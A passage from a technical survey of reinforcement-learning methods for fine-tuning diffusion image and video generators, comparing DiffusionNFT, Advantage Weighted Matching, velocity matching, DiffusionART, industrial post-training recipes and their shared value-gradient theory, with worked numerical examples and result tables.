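The direction towards the good images is therefore also the direction away from the bad ones, and both kinds of image can help estimate it. Zheng and colleagues compare Δ with classifier-free guidance, where the prediction with the prompt corresponds to the good images and the prediction without it to the bad ones.

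One could train separate networks on the two piles and combine them at sampling time, as cPGD does with preference pairs. DiffusionNFT trains a single network, v_θ, and derives two velocities from it:

v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old).

The loss for one noisy image is

L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖².

In this loss, β sets how far v_θ has to move to produce a given change in v⁺ and v⁻, and is not the strength of a KL penalty. With β = 1, v⁺ equals v_θ, so a perfectly good image contributes the ordinary pretraining loss, and v⁻ is the reflection of v_θ through v_old. Training on a bad image moves v⁻ towards that image's target velocity, which moves v_θ the opposite way.

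Expanding the squares shows where a single image would take the network if nothing else did:

v_θ = v_old + [(2r − 1)/β] · (v − v_old).

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.2. At t = 0.5 its noisy value is 0.7 and its true velocity is v = 1.0. If the current model predicts v_old = 0.4, its estimate of the clean value is 0.5. With β = 1, the optimum depends on how good the whole image is:

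| Image's r | Optimal velocity | Clean value it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

At r = 1 the network learns to reproduce the pixel exactly, while at r = 0 it moves the same distance in the opposite direction and then stops. Averaging over all the images that could have been noised to x_t gives v_θ = v_old + (2/β)Δ, as Zheng and colleagues prove. With β = 0.1 this target is ten times as far from the old velocity as with β = 1, so the reward rises faster but training is less stable.

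No term in the loss refers to the original model, so repeated rounds don't settle at a reward-tilted distribution. If each round reproduced the good pile exactly, the probability of image D would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 and then to 0.72, and eventually the model would generate only D. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training.

### The sampling model and other choices

Each round of DiffusionNFT draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts, scores them and makes one pass over them with the loss above. The model that draws the images is separate from the model in training and follows it slowly:

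θ_old ← η · θ_old + (1 − η) · θ.

This is an exponential moving average (EMA). With η = 0 the sampling model is always the latest one, and with η close to 1 it hardly changes. Most runs start η near zero and raise it by 0.001 per iteration, up to 0.5. The derivation holds for images from any model whose velocity is v_old, so DiffusionNFT needs no probability ratios to correct for using images from an older model.

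Any sampler that produces good images can also be used. Zheng and colleagues use an ODE sampler that takes more accurate steps by using the previous prediction as well as the current one. In their tests, ODE samplers led to higher rewards than SDE samplers, most clearly on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Image quality matters more here than in Flow-GRPO because the images are used as training targets as well as being scored.

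DiffusionNFT doesn't use CFG. Training starts from the prompted network without guidance, which produces much worse images, so training on the reward has to recover the lost quality. Without CFG, the finished model needs one network call per sampling step instead of two.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

DiffusionNFT raised the unguided model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while the published Flow-GRPO model took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95 and uses CFG. The two runs began from different scores, however, and a baseline without CFG makes the comparison fairer. Zheng and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO from the unguided model, one reward at a time:

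| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 iterations | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

Flow-GRPO ends up almost as high on the first two rewards, so DiffusionNFT's main advantage there is speed. DiffusionNFT reports that its method is 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time, depending on the reward. The gains can be narrow when a model trains on one reward without CFG. After training on GenEval, the DiffusionNFT model had an OCR accuracy of 0.36, below the 0.59 that the original model achieves with guidance.

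A longer run trained on GenEval, OCR accuracy, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score. It began with 800 iterations on the three learned rewards to repair the unguided model's image quality, then alternated between these and GenEval, and ended with text rendering. The learned rewards remained in use throughout. This model was trained on the scores in the first four score columns below, but not those in the last two.

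| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no CFG | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Original, with CFG | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on OCR | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
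| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

A single DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards almost matched each specialist Flow-GRPO model on that specialist's own reward, and beat all of them on the two held-out scores. It also outscored FLUX.1-dev, which has almost five times as many parameters, in every column. Each Flow-GRPO model trained on only one reward, so the table does not show that DiffusionNFT handles several rewards better than Flow-GRPO would. The two held-out scores, from the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, are also a weak test of image quality because they tend to be high for the same images as the training rewards PickScore and HPSv2.1.

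### What makes DiffusionNFT collapse

Removing the loss on v⁻ made the reward collapse almost at once. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with language models, where training only on good answers is a strong baseline.

Setting η = 0, so that the newest model always generates the images, gave fast early progress followed by collapse. A fixed η of 0.9 was stable but slow. The best schedule also depends on the reward. With OCR accuracy as the only reward, the score approached 1 within 100 iterations under the usual schedule but was unstable. The final setting for this reward let η rise to 0.999.

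Weighting the loss by 1 − t, which favours nearly clean images, led to collapse, while giving more weight to high noise levels made training more stable. The default method compares clean-image estimates instead of velocities and divides the squared error by the average absolute error. On the straight-line path, this equals multiplying the velocity loss by t and dividing it by the average absolute velocity error.

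### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) arrives at a similar loss from an analysis of DDPO. The Gaussian density of a denoising step from t to s depends on the squared distance between the sampled point x_s and the network's predicted mean. To make the step more likely, DDPO therefore regresses the network towards x_s, which still contains noise, whereas pretraining regresses it towards the clean image x_0.

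Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that the two kinds of regression have the same optimum, but that the noisy target varies more. Their proof ignores the errors that come from finite steps and assumes the same noise schedule as Adjoint Matching. In terms of velocity, the extra variance in each coordinate is

s² / [t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²].

The extra variance is zero for a clean target, where s = 0. For a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4, it is 3.2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.8. In the pixel example above, the true velocity differed from the model's prediction by only 0.6, so the network would learn very little from a single noisy target. Halving the step raises the extra variance to 8.1, although a sampler with smaller steps also has more steps to average over.

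To test this, Xue, Ge and colleagues pretrained models on two standard datasets of small images. With noisy targets, the models still improved but took much longer to reach a given quality. The result supports the theorem but probably overstates the benefit for RL, because in RL the random choice of images adds noise to the gradient whichever target the loss uses.

AWM keeps DDPO's group advantage and swaps in the clean target, a change that leaves the expected gradient of a fresh batch the same up to a factor at each time. For an image with advantage A_i, the loss is

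A_i · ‖v_θ − v‖² + λ · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving an anchor model with velocity v_ref. A positive advantage draws the network towards the image, and a negative one drives it away. If the images come from an older model, AWM multiplies the first term's gradient by an estimated probability ratio, exp(ℓ_old − ℓ_θ), where ℓ is each model's average denoising error on the image. This treats the denoising error as a stand-in for the log-probability. The theory of likelihood bounds recommends a weight of (1 − t)/t on the errors, but a weight of 1 or t worked better in practice, so the ratio is a rough estimate.

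The penalty is essential because the first term has no lower limit when A_i is negative. The network could make −‖v_θ − v‖² as low as it liked by predicting ever more absurd velocities. With the penalty, the optimum for a single image is

v_θ = v_ref + [A_i/(A_i + λ)] · (v − v_ref),

but only if A_i + λ is positive. In the pixel example, let v_ref = 0.4 and λ = 1. Image D's advantage of 1.34 would then give a velocity of about 0.74, and image B's advantage of −0.45 would give −0.09. Image A's advantage is −1.34, so the sum is negative and no optimum exists. Averaging over several images helps at high noise, where x_t could have come from any of them, but it does little near t = 0. AWM therefore also depends on making only one update per batch. Xue, Ge and colleagues found λ = 1 better than λ = 3, which slowed learning, but this leaves open what happens with no penalty at all.

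### AWM's speed-up and its conditions

The largest speed-up, 34.7 times, is for PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO reached 23.01 after 956 GPU hours, and AWM reached 23.11 after 28. But this run also used a better SDE sampler, dropped CFG, gave more weight to high noise and changed the anchor from the frozen original to a moving average of the model in training. An earlier set of experiments kept Flow-GRPO's sampling settings and comes closer to isolating the new loss:

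| Reward | Speed-up with Flow-GRPO's sampling | Speed-up with the final settings |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 8.0 times | 16.5 times |
| OCR accuracy | 23.6 times | 19.1 times |
| PickScore | 10.5 times | 34.7 times |

The OCR figures are not quite comparable, because the first is the time to reach an accuracy of 0.89 and the second is the time to reach 0.92. The speed-ups on FLUX.1-dev were smaller, at 8.5 times for OCR accuracy and 6.8 times for PickScore. A range of roughly 7 to 24 times is therefore a better guide to how much the loss speeds up training than the headline number.

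AWM kept improving after it had caught up. Its GenEval score reached 0.985, and its PickScore reached 24.03 with 992 GPU hours, about as many as Flow-GRPO used. Unlike DiffusionNFT, it worked about equally well with ODE and SDE samples. It did slightly better when the images were sampled from the latest model rather than from a moving average of its weights.

### Velocity matching: the target and the anchor

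It seems odd that fresh samples suit AWM and make DiffusionNFT collapse, given how similar their losses are. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, make the comparison easier by writing both in one form,

a · ‖v_θ − v‖² + b · ‖v_θ − v_anchor‖²,

where a depends on the reward and b controls the pull towards an anchor model. They call the general method reward-based velocity matching (RVM). It also covers Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), a 2026 method derived from control theory.

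| Method | a | b | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 2r − 1 | β − (2r − 1) | The model that draws the images |
| AWM, with fresh samples | A_i | Constant λ | The original model or a moving average |
| RAM | Reward weight | 1 | The original model |

For a completely bad image and β = 1, DiffusionNFT has a = −1 and b = 2. In the pixel example, minimising −(v_θ − 1.0)² + 2(v_θ − 0.4)² gives v_θ = −0.2, as before. The pull towards the anchor grows as the image gets worse, and a + b always equals β, so every image has an optimum. This makes DiffusionNFT's formula safer for bad images, but its anchor is the sampling model itself, so when η = 0 each update starts exactly at the anchor, where the pull is zero. AWM's anchor is separate from its sampling model, so fresh samples do not remove the pull.

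RVM does not use likelihood ratios, and Choi and colleagues report that it performs on par with or better than DiffusionNFT and RAM on images and video. That is roughly what one would expect from methods with such similar gradients. Their experiments suggest that the reward matters at least as much as the loss. For example, rewards for preference and visual quality could favour nearly motionless videos, and adding a reward for motion corrected this.

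### DiffusionART: where the instability comes from

*DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mismatch between theory and practice in DiffusionNFT. In theory, the good and bad images give the same direction Δ, so either set should be enough, but training on only one of them collapses.

They trace the problem to an assumption in the derivation. It takes v_old to be the average velocity target over the model's own images once fresh noise has been added to them. A real network's velocity differs from this average by some gap e, for instance because the network is imperfect and the sampler takes finite steps. The push from the two halves of the loss is then

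Δ + αe from the good images and Δ − (1 − α)e from the bad ones.

Suppose Δ = 0.02, e = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The good images alone would push the velocity by 0.07, but 0.05 of that comes from the gap e and only makes the model more like its own past output. Using the good and bad images together gives a push of 0.04, all of it from the reward. The gap's contribution cancels exactly only at α = 0.5. For a less noisy image that is clearly good, α might be 0.9, and the push would be 0.04 from the reward plus 0.08 from the gap. This fits the finding that extra weight on nearly clean images makes DiffusionNFT collapse.

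The analysis also casts doubt on one of DiffusionNFT's claimed advantages. Zheng and colleagues argue that policy gradients on the denoising steps can break the model's link to the forward process, and that training on re-noised images preserves it. According to Wan and colleagues, the force that maintains this link destabilises training.

They then tested why a slow sampling model helps. When they kept the slow model for drawing images but removed the anchor from the loss, training still collapsed, so older samples alone do not keep it stable. When they instead removed the slow model and made two updates per batch rather than one, training did not collapse, because the second update starts away from the anchor and is pulled back towards it. But learning was 15 times slower. This would also explain why AWM is stable with fresh samples, although they did not test AWM.

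DiffusionART keeps the velocity regression but does not use re-noised images, so the gap e cannot enter the target. For each prompt, it averages (R_i − mean R)(x_i − mean image) over the group and rescales the result to a fixed size. This gives a single direction, G, which shows how the image changes as the reward rises. The network then learns to predict v_old − G at every noisy image the sampler visited. Each batch is used for two updates, and a mask blocks changes that would move the velocity too far from its old value.

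Sharing one direction across a prompt works surprisingly well, even though it averages over different good images. If one good bakery image has its sign on the left and another on the right, their average difference from the bad images is a blur of the two. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART learned about as fast as a carefully tuned DiffusionNFT, with no sampling schedule to tune. On FLUX.1-dev, it reached 0.97 on GenEval after 500 steps, against 0.85 for DiffusionNFT and 0.84 for a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. That DiffusionNFT run kept its settings from the smaller model, so its score shows how poorly those settings transfer and is little evidence of how good DiffusionNFT could be on FLUX.

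On the video generator HunyuanVideo, DiffusionART took 63 GPU hours to reach the same visual quality score that DiffusionNFT reached in 1,401. Its final visual quality score was 8.97, against 6.83 for DiffusionNFT, and its motion score was 4.22, against 2.68. Both training and evaluation used the same reward model, so these numbers are evidence of efficient optimisation but not necessarily of better videos.

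DiffusionART does not guarantee stable training either. With a single update per batch, its reward rose quickly and then slowly declined, and in a video run without the mask, the reward dropped sharply around step 200 before recovering. For methods that still re-noise their images, the gap may also be harder to avoid in newer generators. Distilled models learn to imitate guided predictions or to cover a long stretch of the path in one step, so their velocities are not trained to match the average that DiffusionNFT assumes. On a four-step version of the video generator Wan2.1, DiffusionNFT's rewards stopped improving early and ended slightly below those of the Flow-GRPO variant.

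## How released image models combine the methods

Alignment researchers usually train a model on one or two rewards. A commercial image generator has to produce portraits, posters and diagrams, and often edit photographs, so its developers need several rewards and an order in which to use them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO, GRPO and learned reward models as the tools that developers of current models rely on after pretraining.

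The developers of several leading closed models publish no training recipe. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an API page for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, a product page for Google's Nano Banana Pro and a blog post for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0. Wu, Yang and colleagues call their own account of closed models speculative. A published recipe is good evidence that a method works on a large model, but much weaker evidence that the method beat the alternatives, because testing that would take a second full training run with one stage removed or replaced.

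### Qwen-Image-2.0: two RL teachers and one student

Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 generates and edits images. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes 700,000 steps of pretraining, 250,000 more at higher resolution, and about 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on carefully selected, attractive images. Online RL follows, with no DPO stage in between. Alibaba also offers a fast version that needs four network calls per image. Its developers distilled it from the pre-RL model.

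Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe an RL stage in which fine-tuned vision-language models score generated images on prompt match, the most basic requirement, as well as aesthetics and portrait quality. Portraits have their own reward because a general aesthetic score misses details of faces, skin and hair. Editing has one reward for following the instruction and another for keeping a person's face the same, because the vision-language model often missed small changes in identity.

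Each scorer assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. The scorers learn from ratings of single images instead of choices between pairs. Xu, Gao and colleagues argue that a rating shows how good an image is, while a choice shows only which of two is better.

Before training, they generated a group of images for each prompt and kept only the prompts whose rewards varied enough to be informative. They then normalised each reward within the group and added the results, using weights that depend on the type of prompt. The portrait reward, for example, has more weight for portrait prompts. Training on all 40 sampling steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they trained on a subset of the steps, mostly at high noise.

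They call the framework GRPO-based but generate the images with an ODE sampler, which Flow-GRPO's policy gradient cannot use. They also write out DiffusionNFT's loss and describe their work as building on it. "GRPO" may therefore refer mainly to the group advantage, and the update may be closer to forward-process RL.

Their results with CFG differ from those of the original DiffusionNFT work, which did not use it. Using guidance in both image generation and the training loss made the images collapse. With no guidance at all, the rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost the ability to reproduce styles and could no longer depict well-known people. Using guidance only to generate the images avoided both problems. GenEval, OCR accuracy and preference scores would probably not reveal this forgetting, so it may have gone unnoticed in smaller experiments.

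Improving generation can make editing worse, and the reverse, so Xu, Gao and colleagues trained a separate RL model for each task. They merged the two by on-policy distillation. A student model, which starts from the weights before RL, generates an image with its ODE sampler. At every point x_t along its own path, it learns to match the velocity of the teacher for that task by minimising

‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_teacher(x_t, t, c)‖².

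Apart from its weighting, the distillation loss is Flow-GRPO's KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model. Distillation needs no reward model. Because only the teacher uses guidance, the student also learns to produce guided images with one network call per step.

On Qwen-Image-Bench, where a model trained on ratings by 80 professional artists judges the images, the overall score rose from 55.2 before RL to 57.8 for the final model. Creative generation improved most, from 58.2 to 64.9, while prompt alignment rose only from 57.6 to 59.3. On leaderboards where users choose between images from two unnamed models, the model's Elo rating also rose, from 1,115 to 1,193 for generation and from 1,256 to 1,349 for editing. On the usual Elo scale, gaps of that size mean the higher-rated model wins about 61% of direct comparisons for generation and 63% for editing.

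These numbers measure the effect of RL and distillation together. The only evidence for individual choices is example images, which can't show how often one option does better. This applies to the guidance strategy, the use of ratings instead of pairs, and the claim that two teachers and a student beat a single RL run on both tasks. The test of ratings against pairs has another weakness, because the annotators who compared pairs were told to put prompt match first, while those who rated single images judged only quality and realism.

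### SenseNova-U1.5: DPO between two rounds of GRPO

SenseNova-U1.5 is an open model that interprets and generates images, with about 8 billion parameters for generation. According to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), its developers also used supervised fine-tuning, then specialised RL, then on-policy distillation. They trained separate experts for aesthetics, text rendering, infographics and editing because training on all the rewards at once could dilute the gains in each skill.

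The infographic expert combines offline preference training with online RL. After extra training on infographics, it went through three stages:

| Method | Data | Reward or label | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | About 60,000 English and Chinese prompts that ask for text | Text match | Accurate text |
| DPO | About 120,000 filtered preference pairs | Which image is preferred | Overall visual quality |
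| GRPO | Text prompts and aesthetic prompts in turn | Text match or HPSv3++, depending on the prompt | Both |

HPSv3++ is a newer preference model in the same line as HPSv2. For the text reward, a program reads the image and counts how often each English word or Chinese character appears. The reward is

Σ min(wanted, found) / Σ max(wanted, found),

where the sums run over all the words or characters. If a sign should read "FRESH BREAD DAILY" but reads "FRESH BREAD BREAD", the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 4, so the reward is 0.5. The order of the words does not matter, which helps when an infographic has many separate blocks of text. Spelling matters more than in Flow-GRPO's reward. "BAKRY" in place of "BAKERY" scores zero here because the whole word fails to match.

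Both GRPO stages generate 16 images per prompt using the Flow-CPS sampler with 30 steps, and include a KL penalty. As with Qwen-Image-2.0, they use guidance when generating images but not when computing the loss. The DPO stage uses stored pairs and a quarter of the learning rate, with one randomly chosen step per update.

The last stage brings back the text reward, probably to keep improvements in appearance from making the lettering worse. The developers give this reason for mixing text and aesthetic prompts when training the separate aesthetic expert. The reason for using DPO is less clear, because the aesthetic expert improves visual quality with GRPO alone.

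The editing expert learned from about 120,000 examples with a stricter reward. A vision-language model scores how well an edit follows the instruction, how cleanly it fits in, the overall visual quality and whether the rest of the picture is unchanged. It also scores any edited text. The reward is the lowest of these scores, so good visual quality cannot make up for changing the wrong part of the picture. For example, an edit with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.2, although the average is 0.7.

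A student model then learned from all four experts over 800 updates, using the relevant expert for each example. Distillation focused on noisy steps at first and cleaner ones later.

The finished model outperforms its predecessor, SenseNova-U1, on IGenBench, a vision-language benchmark for infographics. The share of individual requirements met rose from 51% to 62%, and the share of images with everything correct rose from 4% to 8%. But the new model also has a redesigned image decoder and was trained on about 59 million additional captioned images. Enhancing the prompt before generation raised the share of requirements met further, to 76%, a larger gain than the one between the two releases. Comparisons of finished models like these provide no evidence that the DPO stage helped, or that it belongs between two rounds of GRPO.

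Neither pipeline includes a reward-backpropagation stage. With only two examples, this says little about how common the method is in industry.

### Preference and rubric rewards for FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about individual parts of a recipe. The team works at Arena Intelligence, which runs the Arena leaderboard, a ranking of models by blind votes. They used DiffusionNFT to train two released models, FLUX.2-dev (32 billion parameters) and Ideogram 4 (9.3 billion), on 10,000 detailed prompts from Arena users.

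Their first reward is a preference model, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model that they fitted to about 5 million Arena votes with the Bradley–Terry loss. They ran parallel experiments with PickScore in its place. Diffusion-DPO trains the image generator directly on this kind of data, whereas here the votes train a reward model that scores new images.

The other rewards use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions that a vision-language model answers about each image:

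- The faithfulness reward checks for everything the prompt requests, with about 18 questions per prompt. If the image contains no moons, a question about where the moons are automatically counts as a "no".
- The constraint reward checks that the image has no unwanted additions. It applies only to the 31% of prompts that a language model classified as strict, such as a request for a spaceship "with no background". On an open-ended prompt, an extra flower may be a welcome idea.
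- Two detectors look for exploits that appeared in a first round of training: garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt asks for another style.

The first three scores are each normalised over the batch and added with equal weight. If one of the detectors finds an exploit, it sets a positive preference score to 0 but leaves a negative one unchanged. Suppose an image for a strict prompt has normalised scores of 1.5 for preference, 0.2 for faithfulness and −0.5 for constraints, for a total of 1.2. If a detector finds garbled text in it, the 1.5 becomes 0 and the total falls to −0.3. A plainer image with scores of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 would then score higher, with a total of 0.4. Passing the detectors adds nothing to an image's reward.

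Training with DiffusionNFT on these totals then ran for 150 rounds, with as many images per round as in the method's original experiments. Ban and colleagues trained one version of FLUX.2-dev without the detectors and another with them, then averaged the two sets of LoRA weight changes.

To evaluate the results, they generated images for 1,000 other Arena prompts and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare them with images from the original FLUX.2-dev. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias towards the first or second image. GPT-5.4 was a second judge. The table shows win rates against the original model, where 50% means no overall change.

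| Training rewards | Gemini: Arena reward | Gemini: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena reward | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With constraints added | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With constraints and detectors | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

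The most reliable finding is that a preference reward needs to be paired with a faithfulness reward, which improved results in all four columns. A faithfulness reward alone also did badly, winning about 37% of comparisons with either judge. DiffusionNFT's multi-reward recipe, which had worked well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, won only 29% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 40% of those judged by GPT-5.4.

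The benefit of the constraint reward is less certain. With Gemini as judge, it added 5.3 points when the preference model was Arena's and 0.4 points when it was PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the result was almost the reverse, at 0.4 and 7.4 points. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, it added less than one point with Gemini as judge, and Ban and colleagues suggest that simpler prompts explain the smaller gains. But applying constraints to every prompt was clearly worse than limiting them to strict prompts, with Gemini win rates of 60.5% for the Arena reward and 52.0% for PickScore.

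Adding the detectors did not raise the win rate in most columns, but the models with and without them often failed on different prompts. One had 204 clear losses and the other 234, with only 92 in common, which helps explain why averaging the two models worked. The way the detectors entered the reward also mattered. When passing them added to an image's reward, Gemini's win rate with the Arena reward dropped from 63.5% to 52.6%.

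More votes made the preference model a better training reward. The model trained on preference, faithfulness and constraints won 53.7% of comparisons when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report results. They also ran each experiment only once, so differences of one or two points mean little.

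Ideogram 4 was harder to improve. Training damaged its ability to render text, so every run included an extra text reward. With the Arena preference model and Gemini as judge, the model trained on preference alone won 26.6% of comparisons with the original. Adding faithfulness raised this to 40.1%. Only the version with constraints beat the original, winning 55.3%.

Votes on the Arena leaderboard provide a test with human judges:

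| Model | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 |

FLUX.2-dev's 69-point gain means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The version without detectors or averaging had already reached 1,190, so the votes do not clearly show that those later steps helped. Ideogram 4's 20-point gain made it the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard as of early September 2026, but given the margins of error, the true gain could be much smaller.

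People cast these votes on the same site that supplied the training prompts and the votes used to build the Arena reward model. The ratings therefore show that the recipe suits Arena's users, but some of the gain may not carry over to people with different tastes or requests. Every run used DiffusionNFT, so the study compares rewards but does not test whether Flow-GRPO or another method would have done better with the same rewards.

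## What the four families share mathematically

The Qwen-Image-2.0 developers called their RL stage GRPO-based but built it on DiffusionNFT's loss. These are more compatible than they seem, because most of the methods covered so far update the network in the direction of the value gradient and differ mainly in how they estimate it. Two analyses from 2026 formalise this, but they reach different conclusions about whether DiffusionNFT fits the pattern.

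### From tilted images to a target velocity

The reward-tilted distribution describes finished images, while the network works on noisy ones. Applying the forward process to tilted images gives the noisy images that an ideal model would pass through. At time t their density is

p*_t(x_t) = p_ref,t(x_t) · exp(W_t(x_t)/β) / Z, where exp(W_t(x_t)/β) = E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ].

The average runs over the finished images that could lie behind x_t under the reference model. W_t is the soft value of the noisy image. The ordinary value, V_t = E[r(x_0) | x_t], is just the average reward, whereas the exponential in W_t gives extra weight to the best outcomes. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

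∇log p*_t = ∇log p_ref,t + ∇W_t/β.

On the straight-line path, ∇log p_t = −[x_t + (1 − t)v]/t, so the same statement holds for velocities:

v* = v_ref − [t/(1 − t)] · ∇W_t/β.

Adjoint Matching regresses towards a target of this form, with its carried-back reward gradient as the estimate of ∇W_t/β.

Suppose a noisy pixel has the value 0.25 at t = 0.5, and the finished pixel will be dark (0) or bright (1) with equal odds. The rewards are 0.2 for dark and 0.8 for bright, and β = 0.2. The reference model's clean estimate is 0.5, so its velocity is −0.5. Raising the noisy pixel by 0.01 raises the chance of a bright result from 50% to 50.5%, so the gradient of the ordinary value is 0.3. The gradient of the soft value is 0.18, which makes the optimal velocity about −1.4 and the clean estimate 0.95. This estimate is correct because tilting raises the probability of a bright pixel to 95%. Using the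 ordinary value in the formula would give a clean estimate of 1.25, which is brighter than either possible result.

The two values can also rank noisy images differently. One noisy image might be equally likely to lead to bakery image A or D, and another equally likely to lead to B or C. Both have an ordinary value of 0.5, but at β = 0.2 their soft values are 0.67 and 0.52, because the tilted distribution gives D so much weight.

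*DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) connects the ordinary value and the soft value by defining a value as the expected reward minus the expected future KL penalty, both under the current model. Before training there is no penalty, so this equals the ordinary value, and for the optimal model it equals the soft value. An algorithm that takes small steps, includes the penalty and keeps re-estimating this value can therefore reach the tilted distribution without computing W_t.

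This also requires removing the starting-noise bias that Adjoint Matching addresses, either by using a memoryless schedule or by also training the distribution of starting noise. Flow-GRPO does neither, so even its optimum only approximates the tilted distribution.

### Reward Score Matching: slopes and random draws

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, build a common training loss from the formula for ∇log p*_t. "Score" here is the usual name for the gradient of a log-density and has nothing to do with rewards. The network learns by least squares to match

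∇log p_ref,t + γ_t · Ψ,

where Ψ is an estimate of ∇W_t/β and γ_t is a weight that each method sets for each noise level. A second term can pull the network towards the model from the previous round. With suitable choices of Ψ and the weights, this loss covers ReFL, DRaFT, Adjoint Matching, DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

In their original form, ReFL and DRaFT have no KL penalty, so they correspond to the limit where β goes to zero. As β shrinks, the target moves further away and the loss weight shrinks in proportion, leaving a steady update along the estimated value gradient and no pull towards the reference. These methods therefore move the model in the direction of the tilted distribution but do not converge to it.

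Reward backpropagation estimates the value gradient from the reward's slope. ReFL takes this slope at the one-step clean estimate, which is a grey of 0.5 in the pixel example. If the reward rises linearly from dark to bright, the slope at grey gives the exact answer of 0.3. If the reward stays flat up to 0.9 and then jumps, the slope at grey is zero. The estimate varies little between samples, but it can be badly biased at noisy steps unless the gradient passes through the full chain.

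Policy gradients need no slope. They multiply the reward by the random draw z that the sampler added, and divide by the size of the added noise:

r · z / (σ_t √Δt).

A draw that tends to raise the reward gets a positive average, even if the reward is a count. Lee and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the steps come from the optimal model, although in practice they come from the current one. The estimate is noisy, especially near the clean image, where the sampler adds very little randomness and the formula attributes the whole difference in reward to that small change. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the estimate's standard deviation is proportional to √((1 − t)/t), so it is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

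This explains some weighting schemes that otherwise look arbitrary. DRaFT-K uses only the last K steps, where gradients are most reliable, while TempFlow-GRPO gives more weight to noisy steps, where random draws are most informative.

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on points in a plane, using a reward for which they could calculate the exact value gradient. Slopes at one-step estimates were badily biased at noisy steps, and full policy-gradient rollouts needed many more samples. With few samples, however, a biased estimate from a shorter rollout could be more accurate than the unbiased one. Subtracting the mean reward, as GRPO does, reduced the error without requiring more samples.

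### Moving computation to the steps that need it

TempFlow-GRPO tries six random continuations at each of nine denoising steps, 54 in all. Lee and colleagues used only the four noisiest steps for GenEval, with 6, 6, 8 and 10 continuations, because the early steps settle the layout and so matter most on that benchmark. They also changed the weights and the clipping rule. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium then reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO.

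That estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues read TempFlow-GRPO's learning curve off a published figure instead of rerunning the method, and their timings exclude computing the GenEval reward. They also introduced the changes together, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

For an aesthetic reward, they did almost the opposite. They kept the total at 54 continuations but moved some towards the cleaner steps, where the estimates are noisiest, and switched off the last step. The reward again rose faster than with TempFlow-GRPO. The best allocation therefore depends on both what the reward measures and the estimator's variance.

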